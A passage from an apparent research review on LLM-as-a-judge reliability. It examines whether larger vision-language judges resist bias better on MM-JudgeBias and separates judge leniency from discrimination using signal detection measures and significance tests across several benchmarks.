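| Gemini 2.5, reasoning | Flash-Lite / Flash / Pro | 0.747 / 0.761 / 0.869 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B / 72B | 0.539 / 0.566 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 8B / 30B-A3B | 0.655 / 0.713 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 8B / 30B-A3B | 0.738 / 0.678 | 0 | 1 |
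| InternVL3.5 | 8B / 14B / 30B-A3B | 0.555 / 0.596 / 0.562 | 1 | 1 |
| Prometheus-Vision (critic) | 7B / 13B | 0.540 / 0.563 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Critic (critic) | 7B / 72B | 0.647 / 0.628 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 10 | 3 |

The score rises in 10 of the 13 steps up in model size. The rises range from 0.014 to 0.108 and the falls from 0.019 to 0.060, and many of the rises are at least as large as the falls.

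This count probably overstates the benefit of size. Six of the ten rises are between price tiers of closed models, whose parameter counts are unknown, and four of those six come from the same three Claude models tested with reasoning off and on. Among models with known sizes, there are four rises and three falls.

However, two of the three falls are moves to a mixture-of-experts model (30B-A3B) with only about 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the dense model that outperforms it. Without the mixture-of-experts models, the open families show three rises and one fall, which is in LLaVA-Critic. Ranking the open models by active parameters still gives four rises and three falls, because the fall in Qwen3-VL-Instruct becomes a rise and the rise in Qwen3-VL-Thinking becomes a fall.

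The two mixture-of-experts falls are not fully independent. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the InternVL3.5 model from Shanghai AI Laboratory uses Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B as its language model. Alibaba also built its own Qwen3-VL models on Qwen3 language models. A weakness in Qwen3-30B-A3B could have caused both falls.

The Qwen3-VL results are the clearest sign that size is not the only factor. Going from 8B to 30B-A3B lowers the Instruct version's score by 0.060 and raises the Thinking version's by 0.058. Both comparisons use the same sizes, so the difference must come from how Alibaba trained the models or how they use their reasoning.

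### From the scores to a separate ability

Lee and colleagues conclude that adding parameters within a family does not consistently improve BD and BC, which they take as evidence that judging reliability is "distinct from general reasoning capability." They also point to o3, an OpenAI model known for strong reasoning, which scored 0.675, slightly below the average judge and below Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off (0.706). They suggest that training can greatly affect a model's reliability as a judge in ways its general ability does not reveal.

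GPT-5.1 scored 0.616 as a judge, against 0.869 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.738 for the small Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, its predecessor, GPT-5, averaged 74.1 on seven tests of visual reasoning and mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 72.8. If GPT-5.1 reasons at least as well as GPT-5, then two models of similar reasoning ability are 0.25 apart as judges, over twice the largest step within any family. This is good evidence that reasoning skill is not enough to make a robust judge. But the comparison is between models from different companies, so it doesn't show what happens as one model family grows.

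The evidence on reasoning modes weakens the case that judging is a separate ability. Lee and colleagues tested six models with and without extended reasoning, counting the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL as one model at each size. Extended reasoning raised the overall scores of five models by 0.035 to 0.077. Jayarao and colleagues found a similar benefit for judges of text. If judging were largely separate from reasoning, extended reasoning should not improve it so regularly.

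The exception is Qwen3-VL-8B, whose Thinking version scored lower (0.655) than its Instruct version (0.738). The Thinking version is the better problem solver on most visual reasoning tests. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, it scores 74.1 and the Instruct version 69.6, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. The separate-ability view predicts this kind of result, but it appears in only one of the six cases. The two Qwen versions were also trained separately, while each Claude comparison uses a single model with reasoning switched on or off.

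Lee and colleagues concede that overall reliability "generally aligns with the model's overall capability." They consider the critic models Prometheus-Vision and LLaVA-Critic more reliable than one would expect given the general models they were fine-tuned from. But they add that training on judging examples did not remove most of the critics' biases, so the underlying model's ability remains important. They did not test those underlying models, so the size of any gain from critic training is unknown.

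These statements are compatible if "distinct" means only that general capability does not fully determine how well a model judges. The scores support that claim, since a larger model in the same family is sometimes less robust, and models of similar strength from different companies can score very differently. But the scores do not support the stronger claim that judging reliability varies independently of capability. Most steps up in size or tier raised the score, reasoning usually raised it, and the three highest-scoring models, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were among the most capable tested.

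*Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of 22 judges that read text and images (15 open and seven proprietary), describes model size and architecture as "poor predictors" of whether a judge stays robust across languages. Like the MM-JudgeBias result, this finding concerns robustness and does not establish whether size predicts accuracy.

### Checking the three reversals against other tests

For a reversal to count as evidence that judging is a separate ability, the larger model should be worse at judging but better at other tasks. The three reversals differ on this point.

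The InternVL3.5 results provide little support for the view that judging is a separate ability. Wang and colleagues report average reasoning scores of 60.3 for the 8B model, 62.0 for the 14B and 59.0 for the 30B-A3B. The 14B model, which has the highest reasoning score, is also the best judge of the three. The reasoning ranking depends somewhat on the test, since the 30B-A3B leads the 14B on MMMU by 75.6 to 73.3.

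Qwen3-VL-Instruct is a better case. The Qwen3-VL report gives scores for both sizes on 13 tests of science, mathematics and puzzles, and the 30B-A3B model leads on nine, including MMMU, by 74.2 to 69.6. It trails on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, by 53.5 to 55.3, and on a test of very simple visual perception by 67.5 to 74.0. The larger model is the better problem solver overall but the less robust judge. Its weaker perception could hurt it on a benchmark about checking answers against images, but most of its deficit as a judge is in tests where the image or the question is missing.

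*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers the cleanest comparison of sizes. It fine-tuned a 7B and a 72B model on the same 113,000 examples of judging, with most of the scores and explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4V. On a separate benchmark with human labels, where the judge picks the better of two answers and ties do not count, the 72B model was right 71.5% of the time and the 7B model 68.9%. On MM-JudgeBias, however, the 72B model was slightly less robust overall.

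That pattern conflicts with the idea that bias shrinks along with error, but it does not show that judging is separate from general ability, because the larger model judged more accurately. The evidence is weak, since the two benchmarks use different samples and formats, and both gaps are small. Lee and colleagues attribute the 72B model's lower overall score to a trade-off between types of bias.

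### How much depends on the prompt

The judge's prompt also affects the scores. The standard prompt requires a numerical score for how well the answer follows the instruction, even when the instruction is blank. A judge may detect that it cannot evaluate the answer but can report this only by giving a low score.

To check how much this matters, Lee and colleagues reran three judges, allowing them to answer "N/A". When both the question and the image were missing, GPT-5 mini used this option for 87% of samples, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for 96% and LLaVA-Critic-7B for 20%. After the researchers excluded those samples, the overall scores fell by 0.017 to 0.053 and the three groups of tests kept roughly the same pattern, so they concluded that the original procedure was sound.

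However, leaving out the abstentions discards the cases that a judge handled best, since "N/A" is arguably the ideal response to an answer with no question. The last column of the table is a rough recalculation that counts every abstention on the five BD tests as a full drop in score.

| Judge | Original score | Abstentions left out | Abstentions counted as full drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.595 | about 0.74 |
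| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.660 | 0.607 | about 0.79 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.605 | about 0.64 |

By this measure, GPT-5 mini moves from slightly below the small critic to well above it. Asking for a number may therefore account for some of the evidence that strong reasoners make poor judges, but not all of it. When GPT-5 mini was given a black image with the original question, it abstained on only 9% of samples and barely lowered its score on the rest.

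The same problem could affect the reversal in Qwen3-VL-Instruct. Half of the 0.060 fall comes from the test with neither question nor image, where BD drops from 0.913 to 0.642. The three judges abstained most often on this test. Lee and colleagues did not rerun either Instruct model with the "N/A" option, so it is unknown whether the larger one would have used it.

They also tried explaining what each score from 1 to 10 means. This changed the overall scores of the same three judges by at most 0.016, so different readings of the scale probably explain little. Telling the judge to break the instruction into separate requirements and check each against the image and the answer raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 0.660 to 0.726, a gain larger than any of the three drops in score from a smaller to a larger model. A simpler reminder to examine every input lowered LLaVA-Critic-7B from 0.647 to 0.600,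 a drop more than twice the score gap between that critic's two sizes.

A difference between two sizes under one prompt may therefore not hold under another. The structured prompt also did not help on every test. For GPT-5 mini, it raised the average on missing evidence from 0.223 to 0.332 but lowered the average on irrelevant changes from 0.916 to 0.889.

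## Whether bias types trade off against each other as models grow

Of the three reversals on MM-JudgeBias, Lee and colleagues explain only the one in LLaVA-Critic. They write that the 72B model gained robustness to irrelevant changes but lost more on tests that are hard for most judges, and that this indicates "potential trade-offs between bias types". On this explanation, a larger model gets better at one part of judging and worse at another. But the results might look much the same if the 72B model simply changed the scores it gave less, whatever happened to the question or the image.

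### LLaVA-Critic, test by test

The table gives both models' results on all nine tests. Bias-Deviation (BD) measures wanted movement in the score, and 1 minus Bias-Conformity (BC) measures unwanted movement. The last column gives the 72B model's movement as a percentage of the 7B model's.

| Change to the material | Measure | 7B | 72B | Movement, 72B as % of 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image replaces the original | BD | 0.238 | 0.147 | 62 |
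| Question deleted | BD | 0.266 | 0.121 | 45 |
| Both of these | BD | 0.420 | 0.373 | 89 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 0.958 | 0.989 | 103 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.452 | 0.250 | 55 |
| **Mean BD** | | 0.467 | 0.376 | 81 |
| Description of the image added | BC | 0.824 | 0.926 | 42 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | BC | 0.929 | 0.974 | 37 |
| Image rotated, flipped or recoloured | BC | 0.869 | 0.931 | 53 |
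| Text printed on the image | BC | 0.864 | 0.942 | 43 |
| **Mean BC** | | 0.872 | 0.943 | 44 |

The 72B model is steadier than the 7B model under all four irrelevant changes, but it also responds less on four of the five tests where it should respond. Its scores also vary less from one answer to the next, with a between-sample variance of 2.6, compared with 6.1 for the 7B model. Both models had a variance of 0.0 between repeated runs, so random variation does not explain the differences.

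Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL shows a similar pattern, but its larger model scores higher overall because the gain in BC outweighs the loss in BD. From 7B to 72B, mean BC rises from 0.764 to 0.858, while mean BD falls from 0.358 to 0.332. The variance between samples also halves, from 4.6 to 2.3.

If size caused a trade-off, most families should show one. Across the benchmark's 13 steps up in size or price tier, mean BD and mean BC both rose in five, all between Claude or Gemini tiers. Both fell in two, which are the other two reversals (Qwen3-VL-Instruct, and InternVL3.5 from 14B to 30B-A3B). A trade-off therefore cannot explain those reversals. In the remaining six steps, BD rose and BC fell in three, while BD fell and BC rose in the other three. Only the two steps from 7B to 72B combined a rise in BC with a fall in BD of more than 0.01.

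### A judge that moves its scores less

Suppose Judge A gives an answer a score of 9, but lowers it to 5 when the image is black and to 7 when someone rotates the image slightly. Judge B also starts at 9 but lowers its score by half as much in each case. The overall score below assumes that each judge does equally well on all five BD tests and equally well on all four BC tests.

| | Original | Black image | Rotated image | BD | BC | Overall |
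|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.611 |
| Judge B | 9 | 7 | 8 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.528 |

Both judges put the three versions in the same order. Treating scores below 6 from Judge A, or below 7.5 from Judge B, as a sign of missing evidence would lead to the same conclusions. The two judges therefore have equal discrimination, but Judge B has a higher BC, a lower BD and an overall score that is 0.083 lower. That difference is more than four times the gap between the two LLaVA-Critic models. The extreme case is a judge that always gives the same score, which has an average of 4/9, or 0.444.

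At the opposite extreme, a judge that dropped its score to 1 after any change would average 5/9, or 0.556, if its original scores were all 6 or higher. That is higher than the actual scores of Prometheus-Vision-7B (0.540) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.539). In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that when a benchmark takes a weighted average of stability and sensitivity, a judge that ignores the content can pass if the pass mark is below the larger weight.

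A real model's scores can become less responsive to flaws even when the model can still detect them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of judges on machine-learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2, which has the same 24 billion parameters as version 3.1, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. The gap between its scores for clean and flawed proposals was 0.24 standard deviations, down from 0.73 in version 3.1. But it still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, its defect counts separated clean proposals from flawed ones by 0.55 standard deviations. Its identical scores are a worse problem than Judge B's, because no cut-off can separate proposals that have the same score.

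LLaVA-Critic-72B's loss of movement was uneven across tests. As the last column of the first table shows, it made 37% to 53% of the 7B model's unwanted movements but 45% to 103% of its wanted ones. For an unrelated question, its BD rose from 0.958 to 0.989, so it lowered its score almost to the bottom of the scale. If it had cut every movement to 44% of the 7B model's level, its mean BD would be about 0.21 and its overall score 0.534, below the actual 0.628.

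A narrower version of the same explanation, that the 72B model relies less on images, could account for some of these results but not all of them. The model responded less to all five changes that affected only the image, whether or not it should have responded. But it also responded less when the question was blank or contained an added description, which less reliance on images would not explain.

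### How the scores are combined

Which LLaVA-Critic model comes out ahead depends on how the nine results are combined.

| Method | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine tests, as in the benchmark | 0.647 | 0.628 |
| Average of mean BD and mean BC | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Average of three groups: missing evidence, mismatched evidence, irrelevant changes | 0.628 | 0.592 |
| Wanted movement divided by unwanted, BD / (1 − BC) | 3.6 | 6.6 |

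The benchmark gives BD about 56% of the weight and BC about 44% because it has five BD tests and four BC tests. If BC had more than about 56% of the weight, the 72B model would score higher overall. The right weighting depends on the use. A team that filters out answers unsupported by an image needs a high BD, while a team that compares systems on intact material may care more about BC.

The ratio in the last row strongly favours the larger model, but it is only illustrative because BD and BC scale the movement differently. Both divide it by 8 for an answer that starts at 9, but for one that starts at 3, BD divides it by 2 and BC by 7.

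### What prompts do to the smaller model

When Lee and colleagues varied the prompt, LLaVA-Critic-7B's overall score usually changed little, even though BD and BC changed more. As before, each abstention on a BD test counts as a full drop in score.

| Judge and prompt | Mean BD | Mean BC | Overall | BD / (1 − BC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, step-by-step checking | 0.580 | 0.744 | 0.653 | 2.3 |
| 7B, standard | 0.467 | 0.872 | 0.647 | 3.6 |
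| 7B, scores explained | 0.420 | 0.894 | 0.631 | 4.0 |
| 7B, "N/A" allowed | 0.417 | 0.915 | 0.638 | 4.9 |
| 72B, standard | 0.376 | 0.943 | 0.628 | 6.6 |

Allowing the 7B model to answer "N/A" moved its results in the same direction as scaling up to 72B on all nine tests, including the small rise for an unrelated question. The 7B model abstained on at most 0.5% of the samples in any BC test, so leaving out difficult samples does not explain the higher BC. Adding an option to the prompt therefore had much the same effect as using ten times as many parameters, and it cannot have removed any of the model's knowledge or perception.

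In the table, changing the prompt for a single model generally trades BD against BC, and the 72B model's result roughly continues that trend. This suggests that the LLaVA-Critic reversal may have more to do with how readily the larger model lowers a score than with any loss of ability. The simple reminder to examine every input does not fit the trend, because it lowered both mean BD (to 0.414) and mean BC (to 0.832).

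The same results show why neither summary measure is conclusive. The ratio more than doubles between the first row and the fourth, although the model is the same, so it is higher for a judge that changes its score less readily. The benchmark's average tends to be lower for such a judge.

The checks with the "N/A" option and the explained scale suggest that forced scores and different readings of the scale do not fully explain the benchmark's general findings. But the checks covered only three judges, and LLaVA-Critic-72B was not one of them, so they cannot show how much its lower BD depends on the prompt. They also do not rule out a shift in general caution, because BD and BC can move in opposite directions while the overall score barely changes.

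Overall accuracy can similarly hide changes in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026) compares 60 judge designs. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one.

### Measuring discrimination and leniency separately

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of perception under controlled conditions, faced the same problem. A person who reports hearing many faint tones may have good hearing or may just say "yes" often. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by also counting how often the person says "yes" when there is no tone. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the theory to language models.

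For a judge that approves or rejects answers, let H be the share of good answers it approves and F the share of bad answers it approves. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination and is zero when the judge approves good and bad answers equally often. The second, the criterion c, measures how much evidence the judge needs before it approves an answer, so a lower c means a more lenient judge. Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, is easier to understand, but it can change when only leniency changes.

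Data from one model family in *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) show why both quantities matter. The benchmark contains 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. Judges had to decide whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. Based on the original reviewers' soundness scores, 641 proposals count as sound and 458 as unsound.

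The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with a standard prompt and with a strict one, which told the judge to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table shows four of the six sizes. The two largest are mixture-of-experts models.

| Model and prompt | Sound approved (%) | Unsound rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, standard | 71.8 | 31.0 | 51.4 | 0.08 | −0.54 |
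| 27B, standard | 92.5 | 23.6 | 58.1 | 0.72 | −1.08 |
| 35B-A3B, standard | 92.8 | 19.2 | 56.0 | 0.59 | −1.17 |
| 122B-A10B, standard | 90.6 | 26.6 | 58.6 | 0.69 | −0.97 |
| 27B, strict | 32.4 | 83.8 | 58.1 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 35B-A3B, strict | 17.2 | 89.3 | 53.3 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| 122B-A10B, strict | 16.8 | 95.6 | 56.2 | 0.74 | 1.33 |

As the judge grows from 2B to 35B parameters, the share of sound proposals it approves rises by 21 points, and the share of unsound ones it rejects falls by almost 12. Ho and colleagues correctly conclude that larger models become more permissive towards weak proposals, but the 35B model also discriminates better. The 2B model barely distinguishes sound proposals from unsound ones, approving 71.8% and 69.0% of them respectively, which gives a d′ (a measure of discrimination) of 0.08. If it kept that d′ but approved 92.8% of sound proposals, as the 35B model does,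 it would reject only about 8% of unsound ones, compared with the 35B model's 19.2%.

From 2B to 35B, the judges approve many more of the sound proposals but reject fewer of the unsound ones. They become both more lenient and better at distinguishing sound proposals from unsound ones, though discrimination remains poor at every size.

Even in this family, leniency does not change steadily with size. The 122B model is slightly less lenient than the 27B and 35B models under the standard prompt. The 35B model also uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it is not much larger than the 2B model by that measure.

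The models' measured discrimination also depends on who labels the proposals. The reviewers had seen the full papers, so Ho and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to label 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. On those proposals, replacing the reviewers' labels with the researchers' raises the 27B model's d′ from 0.47 to 1.05 and the 122B model's from 0.44 to 1.17. Some of the apparent lack of discrimination may therefore come from labels that depend on information the models did not have.

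An AI judge can become both more lenient and better at telling clean proposals from flawed ones without any change in size, as two successive versions of Qwen show. In Zhang and Yang's data, Qwen 3.6 27B scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 27B did. The separation between clean and flawed proposals also rose, from 1.88 standard deviations with Qwen 3.5 to 3.17 with Qwen 3.6.

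### Larger judges are not always more lenient

Anthropic's models show how leniency can make a more expensive model look like a worse judge. With the standard prompt in Ho and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 62.7%, below the 66.0% of the less expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their d′ values were almost equal, at 1.33 and 1.30. Opus had the lower balanced accuracy because it approved more proposals of both kinds. With the strict prompt, Opus was well ahead on both measures, with a balanced accuracy of 69.3% against 56.6% and a d′ of 1.01 against 0.70.

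OpenAI's models differed in the opposite direction. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 approved 35.4% of unsound proposals and GPT-5.4-mini approved 49.3%, while the two approved sound proposals at nearly equal rates. The larger model was therefore stricter and better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, although only the larger model was reasoning.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference when it tested 27 judges on agents that operate computers. The judges had to decide whether each of 1,019 recorded attempts at a task had succeeded. GPT-5 accepted 86.8% of the successful attempts and rejected 87.9% of the failed ones. GPT-5-mini was more lenient, accepting 93.8% and rejecting 80.2%, but balanced accuracy was nearly the same (87.4% for GPT-5 and 87.0% for GPT-5-mini).

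On the 284 hardest attempts, however, the smaller model appears to be better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. GPT-5-mini's balanced accuracy was 62.8% and GPT-5's was 53.8%, and their d′ values were about 0.72 and 0.20. GPT-5's raw accuracy was slightly higher, because 70% of these attempts failed and it is the stricter judge. A difference in leniency cannot easily explain GPT-5-mini's advantage on the other two measures, although the set contains only about 85 successful attempts.

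d′ can also mislead when a judge approves almost everything. From Qwen3-VL-30B to Qwen3-VL-235B, the rejection of failed attempts in the full set rose from 46.3% to 54.9%, while the acceptance of successful ones fell from 99.8% to 99.1%. Balanced accuracy rises by four points, but d′ falls from about 2.8 to 2.5. That fall depends on about three successful attempts that the larger model wrongly rejected.

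### An experiment to separate the two explanations

To test whether LLaVA-Critic trades one ability for another, researchers would need to compare its two sizes at equal caution. Each model would score the same answers before and after harmful changes, such as removing the image, and harmless ones, such as rotating it slightly. The researchers would then choose a cut-off and count any score drop at least that large as an alarm.

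With a cut-off of two points, the hit rate is the share of harmful changes that lower the score by at least two points, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that do. Repeating the calculation for every cut-off from one to nine points gives a curve for each model. The curves show the two models' hit rates at the same false-alarm rate, even if one model's scores usually change twice as much as the other's.

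Each type of harmful change needs its own curve. If the 72B model did at least as well as the 7B model on all of them, its lower BD would reflect caution, not lost ability. If it was better at noticing an unrelated question but worse at noticing a missing image, the bias types would trade off against each other. If it did worse on every type, it would be the poorer judge.

Lee and colleagues' existing scores would allow a rough version of this analysis, although their nine tests use different samples of about 200 each. A fuller version would require using the same samples in every test and rerunning both models with the option to abstain.

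Chen and colleagues use this kind of comparison with seven judges that decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers asked the judges for graded scores and applied the cut-offs themselves. At cut-offs that left at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after harmless edits, the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts on average after those edits, but changed only 31.9% after edits that human annotators said should matter. The researchers also show that a judge that seems more sensitive at its usual cut-off can be the worse judge at every matched level of stability.

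They warn against using different prompts in place of different cut-offs, because a prompt may change how the judge assesses the material as well as how readily it reacts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured both effects in 13 models deciding whether to refuse requests. Prompt type accounted for about 29% of the variation in the criterion (c) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the variation in d′, compared with 91% for model choice. Refusing requests is a different task from judging answers, but the Qwen3.5 results are partly similar. The strict prompt raised c by about 1.8 to 2.3 in the three larger models, while d′ changed by 0.05 in the 122B model, 0.19 in the 27B and 0.29 in the 35B.

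A single d′ value assumes that scores for good and bad material are equally spread out. Cacioli tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in every condition. When the spreads differ, d′ changes with the cut-off, which may partly explain why the 35B model's value fell by half under the strict prompt. Full curves avoid this problem, but only if the judge uses enough different scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly every proposal the same score, so most cut-offs would produce the same result.

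## Whether the reversals appear in other families and survive statistical tests

Models from different companies differ in training data, design and fine-tuning as well as in size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. Models in one family share most of these features, so comparing them removes many confounds. They can still differ in more than size, as Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Scale*, a study of four families of image-reading models. Two models with the same family name may have different underlying language models, image-processing components, training data, alignment procedures or numbers of active parameters. A comparison within a family therefore cannot show that parameter count alone caused a difference.

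Closely related models are also weak evidence about models in general. The first version of *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to reworded instructions, covered three Anthropic models. These behaved much alike, and the researchers concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. They withdrew that claim after testing 25 judges from eight developers, because the judges then differed about as much as the tasks did. They now group judges by developer when they calculate standard errors, which makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. By the same reasoning, a claim about model families in general needs evidence from several families, not just three sizes of Qwen3.

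To show that a larger judge is worse than a smaller one, researchers have to test the gap between those two judges and allow for how many other gaps they examined. Suppose a small, a medium and a large judge get 140, 150 and 146 of 200 verdicts right. The large judge's lead of six verdicts over the small one could easily be chance, so there is no significant gain from small to large. The scores also rise and then fall, so the curve is not monotone. Neither fact shows that the large judge is worse than the medium one, because the drop of four verdicts between them could also be chance.

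### No significant gain: Qwen3 sizes and MiniMax releases

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* audits two ways to upgrade a judge. The first is to use a larger model, tested with four dense Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The second is to use a newer version, tested with four successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. Only the Qwen3 results bear directly on scaling, since the MiniMax releases don't differ in size.

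The researchers compared neighbouring models with McNemar's test, which is designed for two judges that have seen the same items. It ignores items that both judges get right or both get wrong. If the judges are equally good, each should be right on about half of the remaining items. Suppose the smaller judge alone is right on 20 items and the larger judge alone is right on 40. Sixty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 1.3% of the time, so the p-value is 0.013.

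That would normally count as significant, but the audit has 18 such tests, and chance alone will often produce a low p-value among that many. The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction, which limits the risk of even one false finding. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028, the next below 0.05/17, and so on. The result in the example would not be significant after this correction.

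Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B made a statistically significant difference after correction, and only on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.617, and on a sample of human votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the nine MiniMax tests had a p-value below 0.05, even before correction. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, with 95% intervals in brackets. PandaLM contains pairs of answers on a broad range of topics, and Judge's Verdict contains single answers to technical questions, graded on three levels.

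| Dataset | Items | Accuracy, 1.7B | Accuracy, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 0.463 (0.416–0.511) | 0.678 (0.632–0.721) |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 1,997 | 0.625 (0.604–0.646) | 0.688 (0.667–0.708) |
| PandaLM | 894 | 0.779 (0.751–0.805) | 0.769 (0.740–0.795) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 0.595 (0.526–0.661) | 0.530 (0.461–0.598) |

On LLMBar and Chatbot Arena, the largest model is clearly better than the smallest. No single step above 4B is significant, but accuracy on LLMBar still rises by another 0.061, or about 26 items, between 4B and 32B. The researchers tested that rise as two separate steps, which can miss a gain that builds up slowly. A single test of 4B against 32B would give a p-value below 0.05 if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 170 items. That is likely, because even unrelated judges with those accuracies would disagree on only about 190.

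PandaLM shows no gain from 1.7B to 32B, and the difference of about nine items out of 894 is too small to count as a loss. The models had not reached the limit set by the labels, since the best judge on this dataset agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.753, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.920.

The fall on Judge's Verdict looks more like a reversal, but it amounts to 13 answers out of 200, and the intervals overlap widely. The 18 tests probably didn't include this fall, since six steps on each of the three datasets of paired answers already make 18. The labels are also noisy. Human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.562, slightly below the best judge's 0.620.

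The audit's evidence on bias is more favourable to stronger judges. Across eight judges on LLMBar, the correlation between accuracy and order flips was −0.957. The flip rate was 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models. When the researchers padded answers with irrelevant text, verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

That correlation probably overstates how closely accuracy and flip rate are related. The four MiniMax models have similar accuracy, so there are closer to five distinct observations than eight, and much of the contrast is between one company's models and another's. The flip rate also limits accuracy, because a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that flips on 32% of pairs therefore cannot average more than 84% accuracy over both orders.

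### Why repeated votes do not make up for size

If a small judge's mistakes were random, running it several times and taking the majority verdict could reduce them. The audit tested this by sampling the same judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right in 46.3% of cases with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

The votes added little because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. The researchers measured this with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when mistakes are independent and 1 when the votes on each item are all right or all wrong. ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax.

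To predict a jury's accuracy, they assumed that a judge's chance of being right varies from item to item according to a beta distribution with parameters

α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

where p is the accuracy of a single vote. Take a judge with p = 0.70. Three independent votes would raise its accuracy to 78.4%, but with ρ = 0.95 the majority is right only 70.0% of the time. On LLMBar, the typical error of the predictions fell from 0.078 under independence to 0.008 with this correction.

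Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. This result matters for testing reversals too, because rerunning a judge on the same items adds little information about how it would do on other items.

### An uneven curve: rewording the instruction

JudgeSense measures whether a judge keeps its verdict when the wording of its instruction changes. Across 880 items, judges decide whether a statement is true (250 items), rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 (250), pick the more relevant of two passages (250) or pick the better of two responses (130). Each item comes with two instructions that should mean the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

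To allow for verdicts that would have changed anyway, Bellibatlu and colleagues give each instruction to the judge twice and calculate

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep

JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. JSS_para is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under both wordings, and JSS_rep is the share on which it gives the same verdict when the wording is repeated exactly. ΔJSS is JSS_para minus JSS_rep, so a judge that keeps 90% of its verdicts after rewording and 96% after repetition has a ΔJSS of −0.06. A value near zero means that rewording adds little to the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

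The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3. Each cell gives 8B, 14B and 32B in that order.

| Task | Same when repeated (%) | Same when reworded (%) | ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 91.2 / 93.0 / 99.6 | 85.2 / 88.8 / 95.2 | −0.060 / −0.042 / −0.044 |
| Coherence | 72.8 / 78.0 / 97.6 | 56.0 / 57.6 / 70.4 | not read / not read / −0.272 |
| Relevance | 90.8 / 96.0 / 99.2 | 87.0 / 93.2 / 95.2 | −0.032 / −0.004 / −0.036 |
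| Preference | 82.7 / 91.2 / 99.6 | 76.9 / 86.9 / 95.4 | not read / −0.050 / −0.027 |

The researchers do not interpret ΔJSS when JSS_rep is below 0.90, because a noisy judge can look stable on this measure. Let p_k be the chance that the judge gives verdict k under the first wording and q_k the chance under the second. Two answers to different wordings match with probability Σ p_k q_k, and two answers to the same wording match, on average, with probability ½ Σ (p_k² + q_k²). Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected ΔJSS for that item:

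−½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

Suppose the new wording lowers a judge's probability of answering "yes" from 60% to 40%. If the judge answers at random with those probabilities, the item contributes −½ (0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.04. If it always gives the more probable answer, its verdict switches from "yes" to "no" and the item contributes −1. The shift in probability is the same in both cases, but the judge that answers at random seems far less sensitive to wording.

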